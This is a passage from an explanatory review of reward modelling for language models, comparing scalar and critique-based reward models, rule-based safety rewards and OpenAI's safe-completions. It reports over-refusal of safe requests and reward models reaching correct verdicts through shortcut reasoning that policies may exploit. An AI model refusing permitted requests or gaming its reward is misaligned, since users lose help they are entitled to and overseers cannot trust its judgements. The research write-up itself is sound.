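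RM-R1 seems the most transparent of these because its written output includes the weight given to each criterion. If response A deserves 9 out of 10 for helpfulness and 5 for safety, and response B deserves the reverse, those weights determine which response scores higher overall.

| Weight on helpfulness | Weight on safety | A | B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 7.4 | 6.6 | A |
| 50% | 50% | 7.0 | 7.0 | Tie |
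| 40% | 60% | 6.6 | 7.4 | B |

The weights determine the result, and the reward model generates new ones each time it writes a rubric. With a weighted sum of scalar rewards, the developer sets the weights once and can look them up. Sampling many rubrics doesn't give the developer that control. If half of them used the weights in the first row and half used those in the last, the average would amount to equal weights, even though nobody chose them.

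The stated weights may not determine the verdict either. RM-R1's prompt tells the model to assign a weight to each criterion, but not a score to multiply by that weight. In the sickle-cell example, the model discussed each criterion in words and then named a winner, without using the percentages in a calculation.

Training also doesn't enforce the weights stated in a critique. If annotators labelled response A as better, a critique that gives helpfulness 60% of the weight and one that never mentions safety both earn +1, as long as both choose A. Over many pairs, training favours whatever balance best predicts the labels. That balance comes from the annotators, and partly from any teacher model, much as it does in single-preference RLHF. Critiques make the trade-off easier to see but don't necessarily make it easier to set.

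It is also unclear how much a separate reward head depends on the critique. In one of CLoud's published examples, the task is to find the smallest number that is one less than twice its reciprocal. The answer is −2, and the losing response gave −1. The critique described −1 as the only valid solution, yet the reward head scored that response at −0.015, below the correct response's 0.003. The head must have used something other than the critique's conclusion, but the correct order could be luck, because a gap that small gives the correct response only a 50.4% chance of being preferred under the Bradley-Terry formula.

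Liu and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their version of CLoud, where the scores varied little even when the critiques changed a lot. But MM-RLHF's accuracy rose when human critiques replaced the model's, so its scoring head did use the text. A developer could check any such model by deleting the sentence about toxic gas from the critique and scoring the response again. If the score hardly changed, the model would have based it on something other than that sentence.

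A reward model could keep the goals apart by writing a separate assessment and score for each one, with a fixed rule to combine the scores. A and B would tie under an equally weighted sum, while a rule requiring at least 6 for safety would reject A. None of the recipes above does this, although MM-RLHF's annotators supplied the separate scores it would need. Even with separate scores, A might also lose helpfulness points for the missing warning, so the same fault would count twice.

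### The cost of writing first

A scalar reward model reads the prompt and response in one pass, without generating text. A critique-based model generates its critique one token at a time, which is much slower. CLoud's published critiques are around 300 words, or roughly 400 tokens. If a training step samples eight responses to each of 512 prompts, scoring them all would take about 1.6 million tokens of critique. Averaging over 16 critiques per response would raise that to 26 million.

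Pairwise assessments can take even more compute. Comparing every pair in each group of eight would take over 14,000 assessments per step, and RM-R1 allows up to 8,192 tokens for each one. Accuracy improved as Chen and colleagues raised the limit from 512 tokens to 8,192, so lowering it would make the assessments less accurate.

They suggest reducing the delay by having the policy write its next batch of responses while the reward model judges the current one. If writing takes 60 seconds and judging takes 50, a step would take about 60 seconds instead of 110. Each model then needs its own hardware, and the policy writes each batch before it has learned from the previous one. This overlap saves time but not computation. The same is true of running several assessments in parallel, as DeepSeek-GRM does.

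The extra computation matters less for DPO, where a developer can use the reward model once to label a fixed set of pairs. For reinforcement learning, Liu and colleagues propose writing and storing the principles in advance, so that the reward model writes only the critiques during training. A developer could also read the stored principles and correct how they balance helpfulness against harmlessness before using them to train a policy.

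## Do critiques improve reward models and the assistants trained on them?

Researchers usually test a reward model on pairs of responses where one is known to be better, and report how often the model prefers that one. Critiques tend to raise this accuracy, especially for mathematics and programming. There is less evidence on safety, and even less on whether critiques lead to better assistants.

### Accuracy on the same preferences

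In 2024, Ankner and colleagues trained scalar reward models and critique-based ones, called CLoud, on the same preference pairs. They compared the models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs covering chat, safety and reasoning. Writing a critique before scoring improved accuracy in every category and raised the average by 4.65 percentage points for models with 8 billion parameters and 5.84 points for models with 70 billion.

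Both the CLoud and scalar models learned from Llama 3.1 405B's choice of the better response in each training pair, but only the CLoud models also learned from its critiques. CLoud's gain could therefore come from this extra training rather than from writing a critique before scoring. However, the 8B CLoud model did worse than the scalar model when its reward head learned from the teacher's critiques instead of the model's own, so exposure to the teacher's critiques was not enough by itself to produce the gain.

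Yu and colleagues reported that Critic-RM was 3.7% to 7.3% more accurate than the models they compared it with, which included both standard reward models and language model judges. Because the range covers both types, it does not isolate the effect of critiques.

RewardBench has since become a poor way to compare the strongest reward models. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among top models, higher RewardBench scores went with worse results after RLHF. *RewardBench 2* (2025) introduced a harder successor, in which most prompts come with one good response and three worse ones, so guessing would score 25% on them.

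The table shows results from *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). RM-NLHF is the paper's own method. The last column is the average across RewardBench 2 and six other benchmarks.

| Reward model | Type | RewardBench 2 (%) | Average of seven (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 8B | Scalar | 79.1 | 68.7 |
| INF-ORM, 70B | Scalar | 80.7 | 71.8 |
| RM-R1, 32B | Critique-based | 72.6 | 70.4 |
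| RM-NLHF, 7B | Critique-based | 57.6 | 63.4 |
| RM-NLHF, 32B | Critique-based | 78.7 | 73.0 |

An 8B scalar model beat critique-based models four times its size on RewardBench 2, while the largest RM-NLHF model came first on the wider average. The models differ in base model and training data, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of critiques, but it shows that a reward model can score well without writing critiques.

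Wang, Wang and colleagues also conclude that critique-based models gain more from size than scalar models do. RM-NLHF improved by almost 10 points from 7B to 32B parameters, while the scalar models improved by about 3 from 8B to 70B. But the base models behind RM-NLHF improved by nearly 15 points over the same range before any reward training, which probably accounts for much of RM-NLHF's gain.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) made a more controlled comparison in *RRC*, training both kinds of reward model on the same labels from HelpSteer3, a set of about 40,000 human preferences with written reasons. The critique-based model was clearly more accurate on two recent benchmarks, RM-Bench and JudgeBench. As with CLoud, only the critique-based model was given the written reasons.

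### Gains by category

RM-Bench reports safety separately and tests whether a reward model can detect subtle errors without being misled by style. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected the scores below in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, and their own model is in the last row.

| Reward model | Type | Chat (%) | Maths (%) | Code (%) | Safety (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 8B | Scalar | 69.5 | 60.6 | 54.5 | 95.7 |
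| Skywork, 27B | Scalar | 71.8 | 59.2 | 56.6 | 94.3 |
| Reward Reasoning Model, 32B | Critique-based | 66.6 | 81.4 | 65.2 | 79.4 |
| RM-R1, 32B | Critique-based | 74.2 | 91.8 | 74.1 | 95.4 |
| Qwen3, 30B, trained on human reasons | Critique-based | 74.9 | 95.5 | 84.4 | 93.6 |

The critique-based models lead by at least 20 points in mathematics and 8 in code, where writing a critique lets a model work through the problem before judging. The differences are small in chat. The critique-based models have no advantage in safety, and one of them is far behind. The models' training data also differ, and safety scores around 95% leave little room to improve.

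Comparisons on the same preferences give conflicting results on safety. In Ankner and colleagues' tests, the 8B CLoud model did better on safety than the 70B scalar model, even though the teacher's instructions did not mention harm. Ye and colleagues gave a scalar reward model critiques written by other models. Its safety accuracy on RewardBench was 60% without critiques and 59% to 63% with critiques from most of the models they tried, but critiques from the weakest model reduced it to 39%. Accuracy on reasoning mostly improved with critiques.

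A single safety score also doesn't show which kind of mistake a reward model makes. RewardBench's safety pairs include prompts that a policy should refuse and prompts that it should answer. If critiques raise the combined score, they may have made the reward model better at recognising harm, less likely to favour unnecessary refusals, or both.

### Right answers for wrong reasons

Accuracy measures only whether the verdict is correct, and a guess between two responses is right half the time. Suppose a reward model finds the real difference in 60% of pairs and guesses in the rest. It will be right 80% of the time, but a quarter of its correct verdicts will be lucky guesses with bad critiques. Training that rewards only the verdict will still reinforce those critiques.

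Wang, Wang and colleagues compared models' critiques with the ones people wrote for the same HelpSteer3 pairs. When a model's verdict was correct, its critique still failed to match the human's main points 26% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a 7B version of RM-R1. In mathematics, correct answers with invalid reasoning were rare, because a bad argument seldom leads to the right number.

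One of their examples compares two answers about the causes of the French Revolution. The reward model rated both as factually correct and ranked the first higher for its structure. The human critic also ranked the first higher, but because the second contained historical errors. A policy trained on such verdicts might learn from this pair to add structure.

A model's reasons can differ from the reference reasons and still be sound, since people can prefer a response for several good reasons. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, accept this but argue that it matters little in practice, because strong models mostly agree with the reference reasons. On HelpSteer3, only 5.6% of Gemini 3 Pro's correct verdicts had mismatched reasons, compared with 40.0% for Qwen3-14B and 59.0% for the 32B Reward Reasoning Model. However, Gemini 3 Pro also compiled the reference reasons and judged the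 matches, which must have biased the result in its favor. GPT-5's mismatch rate of 11.7% in its thinking mode supports their argument better.

Training on verdicts alone can worsen the reasons a reward model gives. When Lai and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B this way, its accuracy on HelpSteer3 rose from 74.1% to 75.5%, but so did the share of correct verdicts that had mismatched reasons, from 40.0% to 46.9%. Wang, Liu and colleagues found that the share of reasons that praised one response without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%. They call correct verdicts with bad reasons "deceptive alignment", though taking shortcuts does not imply an intent to deceive.

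### Rewarding the critique as well as the verdict

Four methods published in 2026 try to fix this by checking the critique during training. All of them withhold credit for a critique if the verdict is wrong.

RM-NLHF compares the critique with a human one:

1. A language model extracts the main arguments from both critiques and measures their overlap. It uses an F1 score, which is high only if the reward model's critique covers the human's points and adds few others.
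2. A correct verdict earns 1, plus a bonus if the overlap is above 0.5. A wrong verdict earns 0.
3. For pairs without a human critique, an additional model predicts the bonus. It keeps learning during training, because the reward model's critiques change.

Comparing critiques with a human critique makes checking them much more reliable. On 49 hand-labelled examples, GPT-5 mini judged critiques correctly 86% of the time when it compared their main arguments with those in a human critique, but only 49% of the time without one. The bonus raised the 7B model's average over seven benchmarks from 61.6% to 63.4%. The paper reports the second average as 64.8%, which does not match its seven benchmark scores.

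Wang, Liu and colleagues use a finer measure, which they call rationale consistency. They split each human explanation into separate reasons, and a language model matches these one to one with the reward model's reasons. The training reward also depends on the order:

reward = verdict × (sum of the precision at each matched reason) / (number of human reasons)

The verdict is 1 if correct and 0 if not. Precision at a given reason is the share of reasons up to and including it that match people's reasons. Suppose people gave four reasons and the reward model gave four, of which its first and third match. The precisions at those two reasons are 1 and 2/3, so if the verdict is correct, the score is (1 + 0.67) / 4, or 0.42. If the matches came third and fourth, the score would be 0.21. This encourages the model to put the most important reasons first.

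Rewarding the model's reasons as well as its verdicts raised accuracy on JudgeBench from 70.0% to 79.1% for a 14B model and from 75.7% to 82.0% for a 30B model, compared with training on verdicts alone. On the safety part of RM-Bench, it raised the 14B model's score from 91.7% to 93.2% and left the 30B model's unchanged. Rewarding only the reasons led the model to give verdicts that contradicted its own critiques.

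R-Align gives a reward of 1 if the verdict is correct and another model decides that the critique identifies the decisive reasons in a reference explanation, and 0 otherwise. The 14B model trained this way had 76.3% accuracy on HelpSteer3, compared with 75.5% when trained on verdicts alone, and its rate of mismatched reasons fell from 46.9% to 29.2%. Most of the training pairs had no human explanation, so Gemini 3 Pro wrote one after seeing the correct verdict. For those pairs, the reward model learns Gemini's view of why people preferred a response, which may not be the real reason.

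Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, check the critique point by point. One model reads the prompt and both responses and lists the key points that a good critique should cover. Another marks each point as matched (m), missing (u) or wrong (e) in the reward model's critique. The score is again an F1 score:

score = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

For the question about mould on bathroom tiles, response A recommends bleach and response B recommends soap and water. The key points might be that A has clear steps, that A would remove the mould, that B is less effective, that A does not mention ventilation, and that A does not warn against mixing cleaners. If a critique covers the first three, leaves out ventilation, and wrongly states that A warns against mixing, then m = 3, u = 1 and e = 1, and the score is 6 / (6 + 1 + 2), or 0.67. If it left out the mixing point instead of getting it wrong, the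 score would be 6 / 8, or 0.75.

The formula gives every key point equal weight. Overlooking the risk of toxic gas lowers a critique's score by the same amount as overlooking the clear steps, so a higher score does not necessarily mean better judgment about safety.

A correct verdict earns 1 plus a fraction of this score. EnGRICH also uses the key points when every sampled assessment of a pair reaches the wrong verdict, which would normally give GRPO no training signal. It shows the reward model the points that one critique missed or got wrong, without revealing the right verdict, and asks it to try again. If the new verdict is correct, it replaces the old one in training.

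Li, Wang and colleagues trained on 60,000 pairs, 12,000 of which had human critiques. The models that list and check key points learned from these critiques. The table shows average accuracy on seven benchmarks after training with each method. The researchers retrained the earlier methods themselves.

| Training reward | Qwen3-4B (%) | Gemma 3 12B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 62.91 | 63.10 |
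| Verdict only | 65.93 | 67.44 |
| Rationale consistency, 12,000 pairs only | 65.86 | 66.60 |
| RM-NLHF | 66.25 | 67.21 |
| EnGRICH | 69.22 | 70.32 |

EnGRICH beat training on verdicts alone by about 3 points with both base models, and by 3.1 and 4.2 points on RewardBench 2. When the team removed the score for key points but kept the second attempts, the share of the Gemma model's correct verdicts that had unreliable critiques rose from 17.1% to 25.8%.

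The middle rows give reason to doubt the earlier methods. RM-NLHF was only 0.3 points better than verdict-only training on one base model and 0.2 points worse on the other. Rationale consistency did no better, but it was trained on only a fifth of the data because it needs human critiques. Researchers may tune their own method more carefully than its rivals, so another team also needs to confirm EnGRICH's lead.

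RM-NLHF, rationale consistency and EnGRICH also all take their human critiques from HelpSteer3, which covers general conversation, code, science and multilingual tasks. It has no safety category, so these reward models were probably trained on few human explanations of why a response is harmful or why a refusal is unnecessary. The tests of critique quality rely mainly on the same dataset.

### From better critiques to better policies

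The easiest way to test a reward model is best-of-N, in which a fixed policy writes several responses and the reward model picks one. With 16 responses per prompt, CLoud's choices had a win rate 1.84 percentage points higher than a scalar model's at 8B, and 0.89 points higher at 70B. The judge was Llama 3.1 405B, which had also generated the training labels and critiques.

Best-of-N results are weaker evidence than results from training a policy, because the policy doesn't change and so cannot learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes. *RewardBench 2* describes reward models that scored well on the benchmark and in best-of-N but lagged behind others when used for PPO. The lagging models had started from a different model than the policy, or had been trained on different prompts.

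All four teams behind the new methods also trained policies. The table compares policies trained with a reward model that learned from verdicts alone to policies trained with one whose critiques the method had checked. Arena-Hard v2 is a set of difficult user requests, and language model judges score the responses.

| Method | Test | Before | Verdict only | Critiques checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
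| RM-NLHF | Arena-Hard v2, direct comparisons won (%) | – | 39.4 | 52.3 |
| Rationale consistency | Arena-Hard v2, hard prompts | 12.6 | 19.1 | 21.2 |
| Rationale consistency | Arena-Hard v2, creative writing | 41.1 | 62.0 | 69.1 |
| R-Align, 14B | Average of eight benchmarks | 53.9 | 59.4 | 61.7 |
| EnGRICH | AlpacaEval 2 | 39.6 | 40.5 | 42.8 |
| EnGRICH | Arena-Hard v2, creative writing | 15.2 | 19.2 | 21.4 |

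Policies did better in every row when training included a check on the critiques. Four teams found this, which is fairly strong evidence that sound critiques matter for helpfulness. However, none of these tests measures harm or includes a policy trained with a scalar reward model.

Lai and colleagues also found that a reward model's accuracy poorly predicted the quality of the policy trained with it. Qwen3-14B and the 32B Reward Reasoning Model were almost equally accurate on three benchmarks, but a policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving while one trained with the Reward Reasoning Model collapsed. Across the reward models they tested, accuracy had a correlation of 0.22 to 0.38 with the policy's final performance. When they counted a verdict as correct only if its reasons also matched, the correlation was above 0.92 on all three benchmarks. They tested only a handful of reward models,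 so the one collapse could account for much of this higher correlation.

### Scalar and critique-based rewards in the same experiment

RRC comes closest to testing this directly. Wang, Zhu and colleagues used reward models trained on the same HelpSteer3 labels to train the same 8B Llama policy with GRPO. The main difficulty was turning a pairwise verdict into a reward. The usual method has the reward model compare a response with a reference response, then uses the probability it assigns to the verdict as the reward. After a long critique, that probability is often close to 0 or 1, so it gives little information about how much better one response is.

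RRC instead counts each response's wins, either against the other samples or against a small set of fixed responses from the starting policy. The table shows results for 8B reward models and a policy that reasons before answering. WildBench, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard v2 all consist of open-ended requests.

| Reward | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard v2 | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 27.4 | 6.4 | 46.6 |
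| Scalar score | 33.2 | 7.4 | 49.8 |
| Critique-based, probability of the verdict | 35.8 | 7.8 | 48.3 |
| Critique-based, wins against other samples | 38.7 | 9.0 | 56.6 |
| Critique-based, wins against fixed responses | 39.4 | 11.0 | 58.1 |
| The same, with a majority of eight votes | 41.3 | 11.2 | 59.8 |

With the usual method, critiques improved only slightly and inconsistently on the scalar model, despite their higher accuracy. Counting wins made the difference much larger. Some of that gain may come from the counting itself, because the main results include no scalar model whose scores the team converted to wins the same way. The critique-based model also had the human reasons to learn from.

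Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found that reasoning could make a reward model less useful. They trained judges to pick the better of two short stories, either by giving only a verdict or by writing out their reasoning first. The reasoning judges were more accurate at every size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Yet when the judges supplied preferences for DPO on fresh pairs of stories, the verdict-only judges produced the better policy in seven of eight settings. The average gap in peak rating was 126 Elo points, equivalent to a win rate of about 67% in direct comparisons.

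A more accurate judge did not always train a better policy, even when both versions of the judge came from the same training run. A 4B reasoning judge with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than a later version with 82.3%.

This result is weaker evidence against critiques than it appears. The verdict-only judges were trained by imitation and the reasoning judges by reinforcement learning, so this difference in training could explain the gap. The model that rated the policies was also a verdict-only judge from the same family, and may have favored the same outputs as the other verdict-only judges. When a different model compared 80 pairs of stories, the verdict-only side won 42, which is no clear advantage. High ratings also did not guarantee good writing. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the policy trained with a verdict-only judge opened with the same line.

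No known experiment trains policies on scalar and critique-based reward models that were trained on the same preference data, then measures both helpfulness and harm. RRC uses this design but measures only helpfulness and reasoning.

Accuracy on safety benchmarks can't fill this gap because it doesn't show which of the reward model's mistakes a policy will learn to exploit. A critique-based reward model might reduce over-refusal if its critiques correctly identify killing a Python process as harmless, but it might also increase caution if they treat every missing warning as a fault. A first step would be to test both kinds of RRC policy on XSTest and a set of harmful requests.

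## Can a model grading written rules balance help against harm?

A critique-based reward model can address both helpfulness and harmlessness, but the weight it gives each depends largely on its training labels and its own tendencies. Developers can control more of that weighting by writing down what a good response looks like and having a language model check responses against those criteria. The grader doesn't need to write a free-form critique and often just gives a yes-or-no answer or a score for each criterion.

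This approach began with *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), in which Anthropic researchers had a language model compare responses using a short list of written principles. The model's choices replaced human labels for harmlessness. The researchers mixed these choices with human labels for helpfulness and trained one reward model on both, so a single score still covered both goals.

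### Breaking a policy into yes-or-no questions

A principle such as "choose the less harmful response" leaves the grader to decide what harm is. OpenAI's rule-based rewards, which Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) describe in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, are much more specific. The developers start with a policy that sorts requests into categories and gives each category one of three ideal responses:

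- A hard refusal contains a short apology and a statement that the model can't help, and nothing else.
- A soft refusal, for users who talk about harming themselves, responds with sympathy and encourages them to seek help, but gives no methods.
- For other requests, including safe ones on sensitive subjects, the model should comply.

They then split the policy into 21 propositions about a response, such as "contains a short apology", "uses judgmental language" and "contains disallowed content". Scoring a response takes three steps:

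1. For each relevant proposition, the grader reads the prompt and response and answers yes or no. The probability it gives to "yes" becomes a number called a feature.
2. Multiplying some of these probabilities together gives the chance that the response belongs to each of five classes, which range from ideal to disallowed. These chances become features too.
3. A weighted sum of the features is the rule-based reward. The developers add it to the score from a reward model trained only on helpfulness.

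total reward = helpfulness reward + w₁ × feature 1 + w₂ × feature 2 + …

Mu and colleagues split the policy into narrow questions because they found that language models are more accurate on these than on a long policy given all at once. The grader still has to be a strong model. On 518 responses that the researchers labelled by hand, the largest grader answered 93.6% of the questions correctly and the smallest 43.8%.

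The weights come from artificial examples. For each of about 6,700 prompts, a language model wrote four responses of known quality. For a dangerous request these could be a perfect refusal, two clumsy refusals and a harmful answer. The policy already says how they should rank, so nobody has to label them. For every pair in which one response should rank higher, the weights are adjusted to reduce a hinge loss:

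loss = max(0, 1 + total reward of the worse response − total reward of the better one)

The loss is zero when the better response scores at least 1 higher than the other. Fitting takes a few minutes on a laptop because there are only about 20 weights for each type of response.

### One refusal, step by step

Suppose a user asks for a fake bank email that would trick a neighbour into revealing a password. The policy calls for a hard refusal. The table compares three responses, using invented numbers and only four of the features.

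| | Weight | Plain refusal | Refusal with a lecture | Fake email |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contains an apology | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Says it can't help | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Is judgmental | −1.5 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Contains disallowed content | −2.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Rule-based reward | | 1.45 | 0.10 | −1.80 |
| Helpfulness reward | | 0.20 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| Total reward | | 1.65 | 0.60 | −0.30 |

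The helpfulness reward alone would rank the fake email first and the plain refusal last, but the rules reverse that order. The plain refusal scores 1.05 higher than the lecture, so the loss for that pair is zero. The lecture scores only 0.90 higher than the email, so that pair has a loss of 0.10, and further fitting would slightly increase the penalty for disallowed content.

These weights only work with this helpfulness model. If another model gave the email 4.0, the email's total would be 2.20 and it would rank first. The same could happen during training if the policy produced a harmful answer with an unusually high helpfulness score.

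The reward also depends on classifying the request correctly, as it did with Llama 2's safety tags. Mu and colleagues labeled their training prompts automatically, and people agreed with 90% of the labels that called for a hard refusal and 85% of those that called for an answer. When a harmless request is mislabeled as one to refuse, the rules reward the policy for refusing it.

### Rules compared with human safety labels

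Mu and colleagues trained three policies of about GPT-4's size with PPO. The first used only helpfulness data. The second added human ratings of responses to safety prompts, from annotators who had worked with similar instructions for months. The third used the rules. Members of the research team then judged the responses without knowing which policy had produced each one.

| Training | Responses without unsafe content (%) | Safe requests not refused (%) | F1 score |
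|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.64 | 98.13 | 95.8 |
| With human safety labels | 100.00 | 84.70 | 91.7 |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.27 | 97.01 | 97.1 |

The F1 score combines the two percentages, a and b, as 2ab / (a + b), which is high only if both are high. The policy trained with the rules had the highest F1 score, but the policy trained on human labels was the safest, with no unsafe responses. Neither policy was better on both percentages, so which one ranks higher depends on how much weight each kind of failure gets, and the F1 score weights them equally. It even ranks the policy with no safety training above the safest one, which few developers would accept for serious harms.

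The safety percentages are also inflated, because 283 of the 353 test prompts were safe and only 70 called for a refusal. A harder test used 790 requests that a moderation model had flagged as unsafe in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. By the rule grader's count, 69.3% of responses were safe with helpfulness data only, 96.0% with the rules and 99.8% with human labels. About one response in 25 was unsafe with the rules, compared with one in 550 with human labels. Two other automated graders ranked the policies in the same order.

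The difference in over-refusal was smaller on XSTest, where the policy trained on human labels refused 4.5% of safe prompts and the one trained with rules refused 0.5%. The human evaluation included these prompts, so most of the needless refusals in that evaluation probably came from its other safe requests, which real users had written and the moderation model had wrongly flagged.

### Repairing the human data

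The human-label policy in these tests was a second attempt. The first refused every safe request in the evaluation set. Mu and colleagues traced this to a gap in the ratings. Annotators had collected varied responses to each prompt, but only about a third of the safe prompts had a refusal with a low rating. The reward model's training data therefore contained three times as many good refusals as bad ones, and the model scored needless refusals almost as highly as helpful answers. The safety data caused this failure even though it made up only 1% of the reward model's training set.

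To fix this, the team replaced one flawed response to each safe prompt with a refusal from a list of about 50. The 84.70% in the table was measured after this change. More work on the data might have raised it further, so it is not necessarily the most that human labels can achieve.

Rule-based rewards avoid this gap because the grader scores whatever the policy writes during training. If the policy refuses a safe request, it loses reward immediately, even if no dataset includes such a refusal. Rules are also quicker to correct than human labels. In one earlier experiment, some annotators preferred replies about self-harm that gave the number of a US hotline, which is no use to people in other countries. Fixing a mistake like that can require collecting the human labels again, whereas developers using rules can add a proposition and refit the weights.

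### Changing the weights

The main comparison doesn't show whether rules improve the trade-off or just move the model to a less cautious point on it. Tests on a smaller policy help answer this. Mu and colleagues replaced the fitted weights with simple ones set by hand, from +10 for an ideal response to −10 for a disallowed one.

| Training of the smaller policy | Responses without unsafe content (%) | Safe requests not refused (%) |
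|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 84.9 | 95.6 |
| Human safety labels | 99.3 | 75.3 |
| Human safety labels and rules | 96.2 | 91.7 |
| Rules, fitted weights | 94.5 | 93.7 |
| Rules, strong hand-set weights | 98.6 | 87.7 |

(The paper's own table has the two column headings the other way round, which contradicts its text.)

With strong weights, the policy trained on rules scored within a percentage point of the one trained on human labels for safety, a difference that could be chance. It over-refused half as often, at 12.3% against 24.7%. This is better evidence than the F1 scores because the two policies were almost equally safe. However, the grader that measured these results used the same propositions as the reward, so over-optimisation could have inflated the results.

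Besides the change in reward, the policies trained with rules also learned, before PPO, to imitate the ideal responses among the artificial examples. That step alone raised safety from 84.9% to 89.2% without adding any over-refusal, so it accounts for a little under half of the gain with fitted weights.

Weaker graders gave a worse balance. Policies trained with the smallest graders mainly learned to refuse, and over-refusal fell as grader size increased. This fits the errors in the reward. On safe requests, the reward based on the smallest grader ranked a flawed response above the ideal one in 32.7% of comparisons, against 1.5% for the largest. For hard refusals, the smallest grader's error rate was only 5.2%. Recognising a proper refusal evidently takes a much less capable grader than telling a good answer from a bad one.

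### Rewarding whatever help is safe

Rule-based rewards still sort requests into those the model should answer and those it should refuse, but some requests fit neither group. Suppose a user asks how students cheat in online exams without getting caught. A teacher might ask this to set a better exam, while a student might ask it to cheat. If the model can only answer fully or refuse, it must either risk helping a student cheat or leave a teacher without help.

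OpenAI trained GPT-5 with a method that judges the response instead of the request. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, explain that one reward model scores how well a response follows a written safety policy and another scores how helpful it is. Both scores run from 0 to 1, and the reward is their product:

reward = helpfulness × safety

A severe violation of the policy gets 0 for safety, which cancels any score for helpfulness, and a borderline one gets something in between.

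Multiplying helpfulness and safety scores would normally give correct refusals a low reward, because they give the user nothing they asked for. Yuan and colleagues therefore count both direct help, which does what the user asked, and indirect help, which serves the user's wider interests, for example by clearly explaining why the model is declining or offering a useful alternative. A response can earn a high helpfulness score through either.

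The table applies this to the question about exams, with invented scores.

| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps for fooling the monitoring software | 0.90 | 0.2 | 0.18 |
| Overview of common tricks and how teachers prevent them | 0.70 | 1.0 | 0.70 |
| Refusal that offers to plan some revision | 0.40 | 1.0 | 0.40 |
| Bare refusal | 0.05 | 1.0 | 0.05 |

The overview has the highest reward. If the user adds that they have an exam tomorrow and intend to cheat, its safety score might drop to 0.3 and its reward to 0.21, because under OpenAI's policy the model should decline when a user clearly intends harm, even if the information is general. The offer of revision help would then have the highest reward.

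A weakness of the formula is that it barely separates bare refusals, which get a reward near zero, from severely harmful answers, which get exactly zero. The reward steers the policy away from harm only if the policy also samples responses that are both safe and useful.

An earlier stage of training makes this more likely. A reasoning model receives the safety policy with each prompt and chooses between a full answer, general guidance without practical detail, and a refusal with alternatives. The model being trained then learns to imitate the reasoning and answers without seeing the safety policy, so it already produces useful safe responses when reinforcement learning begins.

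### Safe-completions compared with refusal training

Yuan and colleagues tested the method by training two models that differed only in their safety training. One learned when to comply and when to refuse, and the other learned safe-completions. Reviewers from outside the project compared the models' answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, with three to five reviewers for each pair. They judged safety for themselves, without seeing OpenAI's policy.

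| | Refusal training | Safe-completions |
|---|---|---|
| Share of responses rated safe | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Share of comparisons won on helpfulness | 0.30 | 0.53 |

Safe-completions did better on both helpfulness and harmlessness, and cut the share of responses in the lowest safety category by a third. GPT-5 had a similar lead over o3, an older OpenAI model trained to refuse, but the two models differ in many other ways.

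The experiment shows that safe-completions work better than refusal training, which teaches a model where to draw a line between requests. It gives no direct evidence on how they compare with single-preference RLHF, which uses one reward model trained on overall preferences. The experiment also changed both the imitation examples and the reward, so the effect of multiplying the two scores is unknown.

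Automated graders scored the same two models on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users. Safe-completions improved safety on requests with unclear intent, like the one about exams. Safety stayed about the same on clearly harmless or malicious requests, except that unsafe responses to malicious requests for help with illicit acts became slightly more common. Yuan and colleagues think these extra failures were mostly minor.

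Helpfulness rose most on malicious requests, by more than one point on a four-point scale, partly because of how the scale scores refusals. A bare refusal scores 1, safety advice scores 2, and a concrete alternative can score 3, so a model can gain one or two points by adding advice or an alternative to a refusal it would have given anyway. The gain was small on harmless requests, where over-refusal is a problem.

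On 620 prompts about dangerous biology, some of which only looked risky, the model trained on safe-completions was as safe as the one trained on refusals and about half a point more helpful. GPT-5's unsafe answers to these prompts were also less severe than o3's. Graders rated 14.7% of them as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

### Are general answers safe?

In *OpenSafeIntent*, Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested how well current models handle this middle ground. They wrote 115 sets of prompts, each with a harmless, an ambiguous and a malicious version of the same task. For the exam question, a set might include a teacher's version, one with no stated purpose and one from a student who wants to cheat. A response's score is its helpfulness if it is safe and zero if it isn't, which is close to the reward OpenAI used.

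GPT-5.4, a later version of GPT-5, had the highest average of the 20 models at 0.56 out of 1, and the average for all models was 0.42. Part of the shortfall is unavoidable because there is a limit to how useful a safe reply to a malicious request can be. But GPT-5.4 scored just 0.63 on the ambiguous prompts. Models lost most of their points on these prompts by giving unsafe answers rather than by being too cautious. When a model safely answered both the harmless and ambiguous versions of a prompt, its answer to the ambiguous version scored only 0.04 lower.

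General guidance may also be an unsafe compromise. Uppaal and colleagues found that answers that stayed on the risky topic but left out practical steps were often still unsafe. For instance, an overview of how students cheat can reveal which weaknesses are worth exploiting. Models were much safer when they changed the task and then answered the new one in detail, for example by explaining how to write an exam that is hard to cheat on.

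OpenAI's policy allows broad summaries of many such topics, so its safety grader might give full marks to answers that Uppaal and colleagues count as failures. Some of these failures could reflect a disagreement about which answers are too harmful to give. Their grader was a single model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which applied its own scale of harm. The 20 models also differ in far more than their safety training, so the ranking can't show whether safe-completions caused GPT-5.4's lead.

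Safe-completions seem even harder for models when a request includes an image. In *DUAL-Bench* (2025), the GPT-5 family had the highest average safe-completion rate of the models tested, at only 7.9%. The larger models tested still mostly either complied or refused.

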